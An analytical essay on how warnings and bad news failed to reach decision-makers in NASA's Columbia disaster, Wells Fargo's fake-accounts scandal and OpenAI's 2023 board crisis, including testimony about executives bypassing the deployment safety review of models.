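The photo analysts noticed the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the damage. They sent a video clip to hundreds of people. By that afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, shuttle managers had said it posed no safety problem and the analysis could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

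These engineers joined a Debris Assessment Team with others from NASA and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, co-led the team. Managers never gave the team the formal status that would have put it under their direction. The team's only guidance was to report by 24 January.

The team estimated the damage to the tiles with a computer model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The team thought the foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as much (the board later put the figure at about 400 times). Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles themselves, but the engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. A similar model, designed for ice, suggested that debris hitting the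 carbon panels at more than 15 degrees would penetrate them, and on one possible path the foam would have hit at 21 degrees. The team judged that the foam would not penetrate the panels because it is less dense than ice, though some members were uncomfortable with this reasoning.

Pictures from military telescopes or satellites could have settled much of the doubt. NASA staff asked for them three times.

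| Request | Route | How it lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Photo analysts, 17 January | Their chair asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted the military on 22 January; NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes |
| Contractor's engineers on the debris team, 21 January | Their manager asked Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager | Austin asked the military what a request would involve; NASA's withdrawal ended this too |
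| The whole debris team, 21 January | Rocha emailed his superiors in the engineering department | One of them passed on word that the shuttle program was not asking for outside help |

Hale and Austin had acted without Ham's permission. After Austin told her about the calls, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the debris team, and later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted pictures. According to notes from that day, she also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", though nobody had checked whether this was true. A later NASA study for the board described two options that might have saved the crew, a rescue by another shuttle and a repair in orbit. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures would be.

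The debris team took the "no" as a final answer to its own request, although it was partly a response to Hale's call on behalf of the photo analysts. A manager at the contractor had told the team's other leader that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. When the board later asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged.

On 22 January Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He asked whether the readers remembered the safety posters and added, "Yes, it's that serious". He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. Rocha told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having raised the matter with his superior, he would defer to management. On 23 January a colleague in flight operations offered to try to get the pictures for him. He declined because he thought the shuttle managers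 would need definitive data to change their minds.

Ham received one clear warning, when she asked Austin whether foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. His reply began "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. But Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom managers trusted, expected only shallow gouges on this flight. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, and nobody in management seems to have taken that into account.

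On the evening of 23 January, before the debris team had reported, a flight director wrote to the astronauts about the strike in case reporters asked about it. He said it was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### The briefing on 24 January

The team presented its findings at seven the next morning to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later McCormack summarized it for Ham's team in about three minutes, without the slides.

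| Stage | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Calculations over the weekend | A gouge deeper than the tiles; possible penetration of the carbon panels |
| The team's judgment | No burn-through expected, but great uncertainty about where the foam hit and how far to trust the model |
| Slides, 7 a.m. | The mismatch in size, at the bottom of a slide whose title stressed the model's "conservatism" |
| Spoken summary, 8 a.m. | "A lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but no burn-through; nothing about the model's limits |
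| Official minutes of the 8 a.m. meeting | No mention of the strike |

Ham asked whether "no burn-through" meant no catastrophic damage, only some tiles to replace. McCormack agreed. None of the managers asked a technical question about the analysis. They seem to have believed that a competent team had studied the strike and concluded that the damage would only need repair. The board pointed out that even a senior manager who read the slides could fail to realize that they concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

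The summary left out the model's limits, but its conclusion was the team's own. On 26 January, after Boeing's engineers had finished the last case, Rocha wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue. He also worried that two days earlier Ham had wrongly believed the analysis was complete, and McCormack corrected this at the next meeting. On 27 January, a manager asked several structural engineers whether they accepted the conclusion. All of them did, although most structural engineers at the space center still wanted pictures. Ham's team therefore never had to overrule a group of experts who said Columbia was in danger.

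Engineers elsewhere also softened their message. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley center, arranged after-hours simulations of a landing with two flat tires. The results suggested that the crew could survive but the malfunction would be very serious. He sent the favorable results to a wide group that included Rocha, and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. This pattern resembles the selective reporting by participants in laboratory experiments on bad news, though his motive is unknown. None of these concerns reached Ham's team.

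### Having to prove danger

Rocha had warned on 21 January that without better pictures the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Evidence that vague could not prove the shuttle safe or unsafe, so the decision depended on which of the two somebody had to prove. To use invented figures, suppose the engineers had put the chance of a fatal burn-through at 10%. NASA would have obtained pictures under a rule that required them unless the risk was below 1%, but not under a rule that required them only if disaster was more likely than not. NASA's usual practice resembled the first rule, but the debris team faced something closer to the second, and it needed the pictures to prove that they were necessary.

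No manager announced this reversal. The October review had officially classified foam as an "accepted risk", so anyone who now called it dangerous was contradicting a decision that many of the same managers had helped make. Ham then asked who had a requirement for pictures instead of asking what they might reveal. Nobody in NASA's safety organization challenged this approach. Its most senior official deferred to the shuttle managers, and the shuttle program paid for much of the safety staff's work. AI researchers could face the same problem if executives demanded proof that a model was dangerous before giving them time to test it.

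### The comparison with Challenger

Managers may have misjudged the foam without any deception. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had explained the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 in a similar way. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, on several flights before one failed and destroyed the shuttle. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes how Vaughan set out to test whether managers had broken rules by studying three of the most controversial apparent violations. She found a subtler explanation than misconduct.

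*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. The first eroded seal is alarming, but the flight returns safely, so the next one falls within experience. Each safe return then seems to confirm the earlier judgment that the damage was acceptable. This can happen without anyone lying or ignoring the data. According to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), Vaughan also blamed the way knowledge was scattered among groups that tended to keep it to themselves.

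NASA's handling of debris strikes fits this account well. After debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the second day of the flight. Fourteen years later, managers learned of a strike on the second day of Columbia's flight and declined even to ask for pictures. Vaughan recounts that, days after Columbia's loss, Dittemore held up a piece of foam at a press conference, discounted it as a probable cause and said "We were comfortable with it". He had an interest in defending the program, but he probably would not have staged that demonstration during the investigation if he had known the foam was dangerous.

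The Columbia board adopted Vaughan's idea, but this is not independent confirmation, because she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. The emails and meeting transcripts are better evidence, and they support her account of the managers more than her account of the engineers. The photo analysts and the debris team did not regard this strike as normal, yet they stopped pressing for pictures.

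Normalization also only partly explains the October decision. NASA had kept the stricter label for nearly twenty years and dropped it just when it could have delayed a launch, which familiarity alone doesn't easily explain. That flight had to bring home a space station crew close to its 180-day limit, and a delay would have threatened the Node 2 date. The board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision. NASA probably found the milder label reasonable because of its past success, and the label also helped it keep to the schedule.

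### How far mixed messages were to blame

The clearest inconsistency was that NASA told employees to speak up but then required a "mandatory" reason that the debris team could not define. Rocha's unsent email shows that at least one engineer had the safety slogan in mind as he decided whether to protest. But he said he held back out of respect for the chain of command, which could have stopped him even under a perfectly consistent leader. Other members of the debris team told the investigators that people who raised contrary views risked ridicule from colleagues and managers, but they did not trace this fear to a particular broken promise.

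Evidence that a leader told different groups incompatible things is much weaker. Ham's "lousy" email comes closest, because she privately rejected an argument that the program had officially accepted. The board's chronology does not record anyone telling the debris team her opinion, which might have pressed harder if it had known. But Ham was giving her boss a candid view, and there is no sign that she praised the argument to anyone else. Her main worry was that the argument would not justify the next launch.

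The debris team thought Ham had rejected its request, while she maintained that she did not know it had made one. Informal calls and unclear authority are enough to explain this, even if no leader told each side what it wanted to hear. NASA's offices had contradicted each other on foam for years. In 1992, one called it an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue.

Managers also mistook silence for a lack of problems, as Stafford's directors had. After the accident, the managers said engineers with a safety concern had a duty to report it. The board replied that managers had failed to hear the concerns partly because they had not asked or listened.

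### What NASA changed

After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety staff at its other centers still depended on funding from the programs they oversaw. One official at the Johnson Space Center had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

The Columbia board concluded that an independent technical authority should control the safety requirements and decide when to waive them, because program managers are also responsible for cost and schedule. One of its models was the US Navy's nuclear reactor program, whose leaders think management should examine a decision more critically when there is no minority opinion.

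NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, with funding independent of the programs they check. Its rules also let anyone who disagrees with a decision dissent formally. Both sides write down the facts they agree on and their competing arguments, and send these to the next level of management. An appeal can go as far as the head of the agency. Under such a rule, Rocha could have appealed to managers above his superiors without breaking protocol. He would still have had to start the process, and fear of ridicule could have discouraged him.

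The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, is a recent test of these reforms. The capsule lost the ability to maneuver as it approached the space station. NASA brought it back without its two astronauts, who stayed in orbit until March 2025. A NASA team completed an investigation in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* lists the team's findings as hardware failures, gaps in testing, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns".

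Scientific American reported that when NASA published the findings in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership. He said NASA should have declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, from the start. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the program and keep flights on schedule.

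The Starliner decision uncomfortably resembles the one in October 2002, when managers protecting a schedule also gave a dangerous event a milder label. Independent technical authorities evidently did not remove the temptation to do so. This time, though, NASA did not risk the astronauts' lives on a capsule it had reason to doubt. The episode is weaker evidence about the dissent process, because pressure from above could have kept engineers quiet or led managers to overrule their objections. A formal right to appeal would help only if engineers were willing to use it and someone senior was willing to act on what they said.

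## Wells Fargo's sales practices, 2011 to 2016

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, complained for years that sales targets were pushing staff to cheat. Unlike NASA's engineers, who mostly held back from protesting, they called the bank's ethics line, wrote to its top executives and went to newspapers. In 2013 more than 1,200 people lost their jobs or resigned over sales violations, yet the directors did not learn the full scale of the problem until September 2016.

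The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw. Their law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in how the report portrayed the board. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that an influential shareholder adviser was recommending votes against all four. *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) argues that the report largely ignored the board's own role.

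The other main source is the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* from January 2020, in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, accused five former executives of misconduct. The charges are allegations, but the document also quotes sworn testimony.

### How targets led to fake accounts

The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007. Each year its leaders raised the number of products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, that staff had to sell. People at the bank called the targets "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked the districts. In Los Angeles, district managers dressed in costumes and formed a gauntlet, and each manager ran down it to a whiteboard to report the number of sales.

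Employees who could not find enough willing customers opened accounts and ordered debit cards without asking. Some moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as if the customer was using it, a practice the bank called simulated funding. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey the customers. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts. A consultant later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorized, but nobody knows how many were fake.

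The problem also grew because each year's target built on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch can make 1,000 genuine sales a year and its target rises by 10% annually. In the first year it needs 1,100 sales, so 100 have to be worthless. In the second it needs 1,210, and in the third it needs 1,331, about a quarter of which have to be worthless.

### Ethics training and sales rankings

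The bank had told staff since at least 2002 that dishonest selling violated its values. A task force that year created training on the code of ethics, the consequences of "gaming" the sales system and how to report it. Another project in 2011 and 2012 led to more training and better monitoring. The project's leader also recommended that the bank stop raising sales goals. The bank lowered the goals slightly for 2013, but they were still unattainable.

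Praise and promotion depended heavily on sales. The head of the Arizona branches took the state from last place to first in the rankings within two years, and Tolstedt held her up as a model. One of the Arizona head's managers complained that the state's district managers were teaching branches to open several accounts at once for "false customer needs". In January 2012 a marketing leader in the Community Bank wrote that the message reaching employees was "Solutions continue to be king". "Solutions" was the bank's word for products.

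Managers rarely told employees explicitly to cheat. One employee told the bank's investigators that "everyone was aware of what was implied" when a manager said, late in the day, that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts.

Staff believed they could lose their jobs for missing sales goals or for cheating to meet them. According to the OCC, an employee wrote to Tolstedt and the bank's general counsel in 2012 that people who missed their goals faced dismissal, and added, "cheat to meet the unreasonable goals and you will be terminated when caught". Witnesses told the directors' lawyers that the bank sometimes dismissed people for missing sales goals, but the lawyers could not establish how many. Two witnesses said the Community Bank's personnel department told managers to stop these dismissals in about 2013 or 2014.

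### Who knew how many people had gone

The bank's internal investigators counted the employees who left over sales violations. The count reached executives years before it reached the directors.

| When | Who received a figure | The figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | The bank's personnel director | 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011; 1,142 in 2012 |
| Late 2013 | John Stumpf, chief executive and chairman of the board | About 1,000 a year, or 1% of the Community Bank's staff |
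| April 2014 | A committee of senior executives that oversaw risk | About 1,000 dismissals in 2013 |
| May 2015 | The board's Risk Committee | 230 dismissals, from one investigation covering 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | The board's Audit and Examination Committee | 1,327 dismissals and resignations in 2014; 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | The whole board | About 5,300 dismissals from January 2011 to March 2016 |

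(The yearly counts add up to more than 5,300, probably because they include people who resigned.)

No report to the board listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk until February 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had exposed some of the abuses. A year later executives downgraded the risk from high to medium. In April 2015 Tolstedt told the Risk Committee that 93% of branches had acceptable sales quality and that complaints about it to the ethics line had fallen by 10%. She blamed the remaining problems on individual employees. The committee found her account too optimistic. A week later the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the committee asked for another presentation.

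Stumpf told the people drafting the document that the directors would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed. A later draft said that about 1% of branch staff had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and again in 2014. A lawyer asked where the figure came from, and during a conference call somebody deleted it. None of the participants the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's chief risk officer, called the figure unreliable and that Tolstedt backed her. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure, and gave counts of 1,229 people for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014.

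On 19 May the committee heard instead about the 230 people, about 9% of the two-year total, who were dismissed after an investigation that had begun in southern California. The number was accurate for that investigation, but several directors thought it was roughly the total for the whole Community Bank. Even 230 shocked them, and one participant wrote that the committee felt blindsided. Tolstedt and her colleagues also said the cause was intentional misconduct by employees, not the sales goals or the pay system.

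Tolstedt also limited other routes for information. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, that the sales goals were unrealistic. Loughlin invited the Community Bank to explain its goals to the senior executives' risk committee and spoke to Stevens's managers. Tolstedt then phoned Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin. He called the order "ridiculous", but he had no authority over Tolstedt.

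### One employee at a time

Executives could see large numbers of dismissals and still believe nothing was wrong with the sales system. When Stumpf learned that 1% of staff lost their jobs over sales violations each year, he concluded the other 99% were behaving properly. In May 2015 he emailed a colleague, "This is not systemic." Matthew Raphaelson, the Community Bank's head of planning, was responsible for the sales goals. He had found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low.

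But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in ten, 10% of the staff were breaking the rules each year. Part of its monitoring was also very lenient. The Community Bank looked for employees who had falsified phone numbers by identifying those with at least 50 suspicious changes in three months.

Other departments also dealt with each case separately. Employment lawyers estimated what each dismissal might cost in court, and the total was small. The personnel department held most of the relevant records but had no way to combine them. Auditors rated the controls effective because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders, but they did not ask why there were so many offenders. In 2013 and 2014 they rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong". An AI lab could make the same mistake if it fixed each failure of a model's safeguards without asking what the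 failures had in common.

As early as 2004, a manager in internal investigations reported that annual gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. The manager concluded that employees cheated because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended reducing or abolishing sales goals. The report reached the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and others, but the directors' lawyers found no evidence that the recommendations went any higher. Four months after the report, a task force sent Tolstedt a memo about its work on gaming that left out the report's contents.

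### The ethics line

The OCC alleged that calls to the ethics line rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and that nearly half the cases investigators took up from the line concerned sales violations. The 10% fall Tolstedt reported could still be accurate, because it covered only complaints about sales quality. Even if it was, it was weak evidence of improvement, since people also complain less when they stop expecting it to help. Stumpf agreed under oath that employees had done all they could to alert senior leaders.

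Some former employees told reporters that the bank had punished them for speaking up. The directors' lawyers reported in April 2017 that they had not identified a pattern of retaliation, but they described their review as limited and unfinished. They had read ten case files from 2011 to 2013 and found no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation. They had also approached 11 former employees, but only three agreed to talk.

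Separately, the bank's outside employment lawyers examined the files of 885 people whom the bank had disciplined within a year of their giving their names to the ethics line, or who had alleged retaliation in the press. The employment lawyers thought eight of the files raised concerns, and the directors' lawyers were still checking those and ten others.

Some callers would have faced discipline anyway, so the figure of 885 is not a count of retaliation cases. To detect a pattern, the lawyers would have needed to compare callers with similar employees who had not called. Files are also poor evidence of motive, because a manager who wants to punish a caller can usually find another reason to record. The review therefore neither confirmed the allegations nor cleared the bank.

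### Whether incentives alone explain the case

Employees opened most of the fake accounts because they could be fired for missing sales targets. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, while the targets became harder to reach. Allegations fell to 958 by early 2016, after the bank had eased the targets. In 2005, customers put a meaningful deposit into about 90% of new checking and savings accounts. That share fell below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016.

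The improvement after 2013 is weaker evidence than the decline before it. The bank was watching staff more closely by then, which may have deterred some of them. It also paused part of its monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, which could have lowered the number of cases it found. And it had begun to include deposits in branch bankers' bonus plans, which gave them a new reason to get accounts funded.

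Bonuses seem to have mattered less than fear. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations, and found that they often blamed pressure to sell but seldom mentioned bonuses. The lawyers acknowledged that these explanations may have been partly self-serving.

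A bank that openly put sales above honesty would probably have ended up with as many fake accounts. But pressure on branch staff cannot explain why the Risk Committee was told 230 when it had asked for the total. The OCC alleged that senior executives profited from the sales model and deliberately ignored its effects. The directors' lawyers thought that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson probably withheld information so they could deal with the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed.

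### What the conflicting messages added

The bank's ethical message probably did the most harm through its effect on executives. Because the bank had trained staff not to cheat, executives could more easily see each person who cheated as disobedient and blame only the employees. More cheating then seemed to call for more training and dismissals rather than a change to the sales goals.

There is less evidence that broken promises silenced branch staff, who kept complaining. Senior leaders in the Community Bank were often afraid to disagree with Tolstedt, but witnesses described her as consistently hostile to bad news, which could explain their fear without any inconsistency.

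Some executives gave different accounts of the sales goals to different people. In May 2014 Tolstedt told senior colleagues that lowering the goals "encourages the right behaviors", but a year later the Risk Committee heard that the goals were not the root cause. Someone could believe both statements, but the directors would have learned more from the first. In the summer of 2015 Stumpf challenged Tolstedt to try running the Community Bank without sales goals, but continued to defend them in public.

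The clearest damage came from not correcting the directors' figure for dismissals. In February 2016 the committee that set executives' pay still thought the bank had dismissed roughly 230 people, mostly in southern California, although Stumpf had known for more than two years that the number was about 1,000 a year. Several members questioned whether Tolstedt should be treated like the other senior executives, but gave way when Stumpf insisted.

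### Whether the directors could have found out

The Audit and Examination Committee had received reports mentioning sales violations since at least 2002, but before 2014 the directors would have had to look hard to notice them. The violations appeared among embezzlement and other misconduct in long packets of documents, and nobody pointed them out.

By the spring of 2014, the directors could probably have learned the approximate number of dismissals by asking one well-chosen question. Their chairman, Stumpf, knew it, and so did Loughlin, who regularly reported to the board. Enrique Hernandez, the head of the Risk Committee, often discussed sales practices with Loughlin. At the May 2015 meeting, Hernandez challenged the 50-change threshold, but several directors still left believing that 200 to 300 people had been dismissed. Loughlin, who was on vacation, and Stumpf both missed the meeting.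 If the committee had asked internal investigations for its count, it could have compared that count with the 230.

If the directors had compared the reports they already had, they could have been misled further. In February 2015 the risk department said the danger had fallen, the auditors reported no significant problems, and the personnel director agreed with Loughlin that the Community Bank had acted appropriately. Their agreement was weaker evidence than three separate opinions would have been, because the risk department depended on Russ Anderson for much of its information and the auditors had mainly tested whether the bank's controls worked as intended. The count of dismissals was better evidence because it came from investigators who did not report to Tolstedt.

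Wells Fargo's directors conceded that the board should have centralized risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They did not say that the board should have gotten the number from someone else.

### The executives' defenses and penalties

The bank agreed to pay $190 million in penalties in September 2016 and abolished its sales goals soon afterwards. Stumpf told Congress that he was "fully accountable" and resigned in October. The board took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders and dismissed five Community Bank executives for cause, including Tolstedt and Russ Anderson.

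According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, Stumpf later paid a penalty of $17.5 million, former general counsel James Strother paid $3.5 million, and Loughlin paid $1.25 million. The OCC also banned Stumpf and Tolstedt from banking. Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, and her sentence included six months of home confinement.

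Russ Anderson denied the regulator's charges throughout. She told American Banker that every bank is a sales organization and that Wells Fargo was in some cases better than other banks at finding misconduct. She also argued that 5,300 dismissals over five years, in a bank with 6,000 branches, amounted to less than one per branch per year. The rate was in fact about one a year for every six branches, but like Stumpf's 1%, it counts only the people the bank caught. She added that the regulator had paid little attention to the issue before the Los Angeles lawsuit.

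In January 2025 the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that Russ Anderson had given examiners false or misleading information and had failed to pass on known risks. It fined her $10 million and banned her from banking. She appealed, and in October the two sides settled through a *Consent Order* (2025) that set the decision aside and imposed no fine. She admitted nothing, and may work at a bank again if she shows its chief executive the order. Her lawyers said the OCC had finally understood that its case "never had merit", while the OCC maintained that all its actions were warranted.

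David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who was responsible for auditing the Community Bank, also had their penalties reduced on appeal. In January 2025 the OCC ordered them to pay a combined $8.5 million, but in April it announced that it had settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000 (OCC, 2025). Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that neither admitted the allegations and that McLinko's lawyer said he "did nothing wrong".

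These settlements did not decide whether the charges were true. The order in Russ Anderson's case expressly states that it is not a judgment on the merits, so there is now no legal finding in force on whether she misled the regulator. The directors' account of how the 1% figure disappeared is still based on the emails.

Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf, left in 2019 and later sued the bank for about $34 million in pay he said it had wrongly withheld. Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit* reports that the bank won in a California state court.

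## OpenAI's safety board and the removal of its chief executive, 2023

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, secretly sent three of the company's directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. The directors therefore received this information without going through Altman, whereas Wells Fargo's directors could not get a reliable count of dismissals from the executives it would have embarrassed. OpenAI's board removed Altman that November, but he returned within days. He denies that he was dishonest.

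Most of the details came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack Altman's credibility. The lawyers had an incentive to choose the most damaging passages. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, have also each founded an AI company since leaving. But Sutskever still held an OpenAI stake that he valued at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he stood to lose money if his testimony hurt the company.

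### The claim about legal clearance

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper update of GPT-4, in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that models reaching certain levels of capability had to be reviewed by the deployment safety board (DSB) before release. Microsoft describes the DSB as a joint body of the two companies with procedures dating from 2021. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, so people could disagree in good faith about whether the update needed another review.

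Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said "No".

She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that there was "misalignment" between the two men and that what each was saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

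If Altman had ordered Murati to skip the review, she would have known the decision was his and could have argued with him. A ruling from the lawyers is much harder to argue with. If she had believed they had made one, she might also have told her staff that the lawyers had cleared the model.

Her testimony is good evidence that Altman's account differed from what Kwon told her. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because Kwon might have given him a tentative answer that he took as clearance, or might have told the two of them different things. The accusation is that Altman misreported someone else's opinion, so this is not quite a case of inconsistent messages, in which he would have expressed two incompatible opinions of his own.

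Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The question was hypothetical, and Murati's sworn account contradicts the assumption that nobody reviewed the model.

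A DSB review also gave only limited reassurance. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, testified that building AI models is more like alchemy than chemistry. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that she described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### The earlier test in India

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed to establish good habits before the technology became more powerful.

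Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's new chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023. If this was the same test, it happened more than nine months before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo.

Some news reports have merged the two events. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, the former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman cited the legal department to avoid a review of GPT-4 Turbo before its launch in India. But in the deposition extract that Heath (2026) published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer asks her about the two events separately, and she answers yes to each.

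The two events also involve different accusations. In the Indian case, Microsoft ran a test before the DSB had reviewed the model, and Altman allegedly failed to tell the directors. In the case of GPT-4 Turbo, he allegedly made a false statement about the lawyers, but the review took place, so the alleged statement did not put an unreviewed model in front of the public.

News reports of the trial are unreliable on other details too. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, while The Standard reports that she said this about Altman. The second version is more likely, since in 2022 she had complained to Altman in writing about chaos, more than four years after Musk left the board.

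### From a complaint to a secret memo

Murati first complained to Altman himself. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with him. She wrote that constant changes of priority were disrupting the company's work. She also said he often gave her conflicting messages, saying both that a person or team was failing and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she wouldn't have to hear them from others.

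It is not clear that this helped. A section of Sutskever's later memo was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If Murati believed that Altman had punished her for being candid, she had a good reason to take her next complaint to someone else.

According to Reuters, Sutskever testified in court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had considered it for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession. By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

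Sutskever discussed his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled the memo in response, and testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman using a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, the person best placed to dispute its evidence, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In the deposition, Sutskever did not support this prediction with an example of Altman suppressing an earlier complaint.

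On 16 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had added significantly to the board's own. The public announcement said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

### Telling two people different things

The memo's clearest example of inconsistent messages concerns Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever had written that Altman lied and set Pachocki against him. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". The lawyer asked if Sutskever had perceived this as lying, but Sutskever's own lawyer objected and Sutskever did not answer.

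Sutskever's answer is better evidence than the story about Kwon in one respect. He was one of the two people Altman allegedly misled, so he could know firsthand what Altman had told him. But his answer was a single sentence about how to run the company, and he did not connect the contradiction with a safety decision.

Another complaint in the memo was that Altman had refused to take a position when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He did not know exactly what they were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them.

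This resembles Farrell and Gibbons's example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Altman might have had good reasons to avoid an answer that could have made him lose Amodei or Brockman. It would be unfair to call this lying, and nothing in the complaint shows that he gave the two men incompatible answers. Murati testified that similar problems persisted after Altman's return. According to Robertson and colleagues' summary, he put off controversial decisions or never made them, and told people what they wanted to hear.

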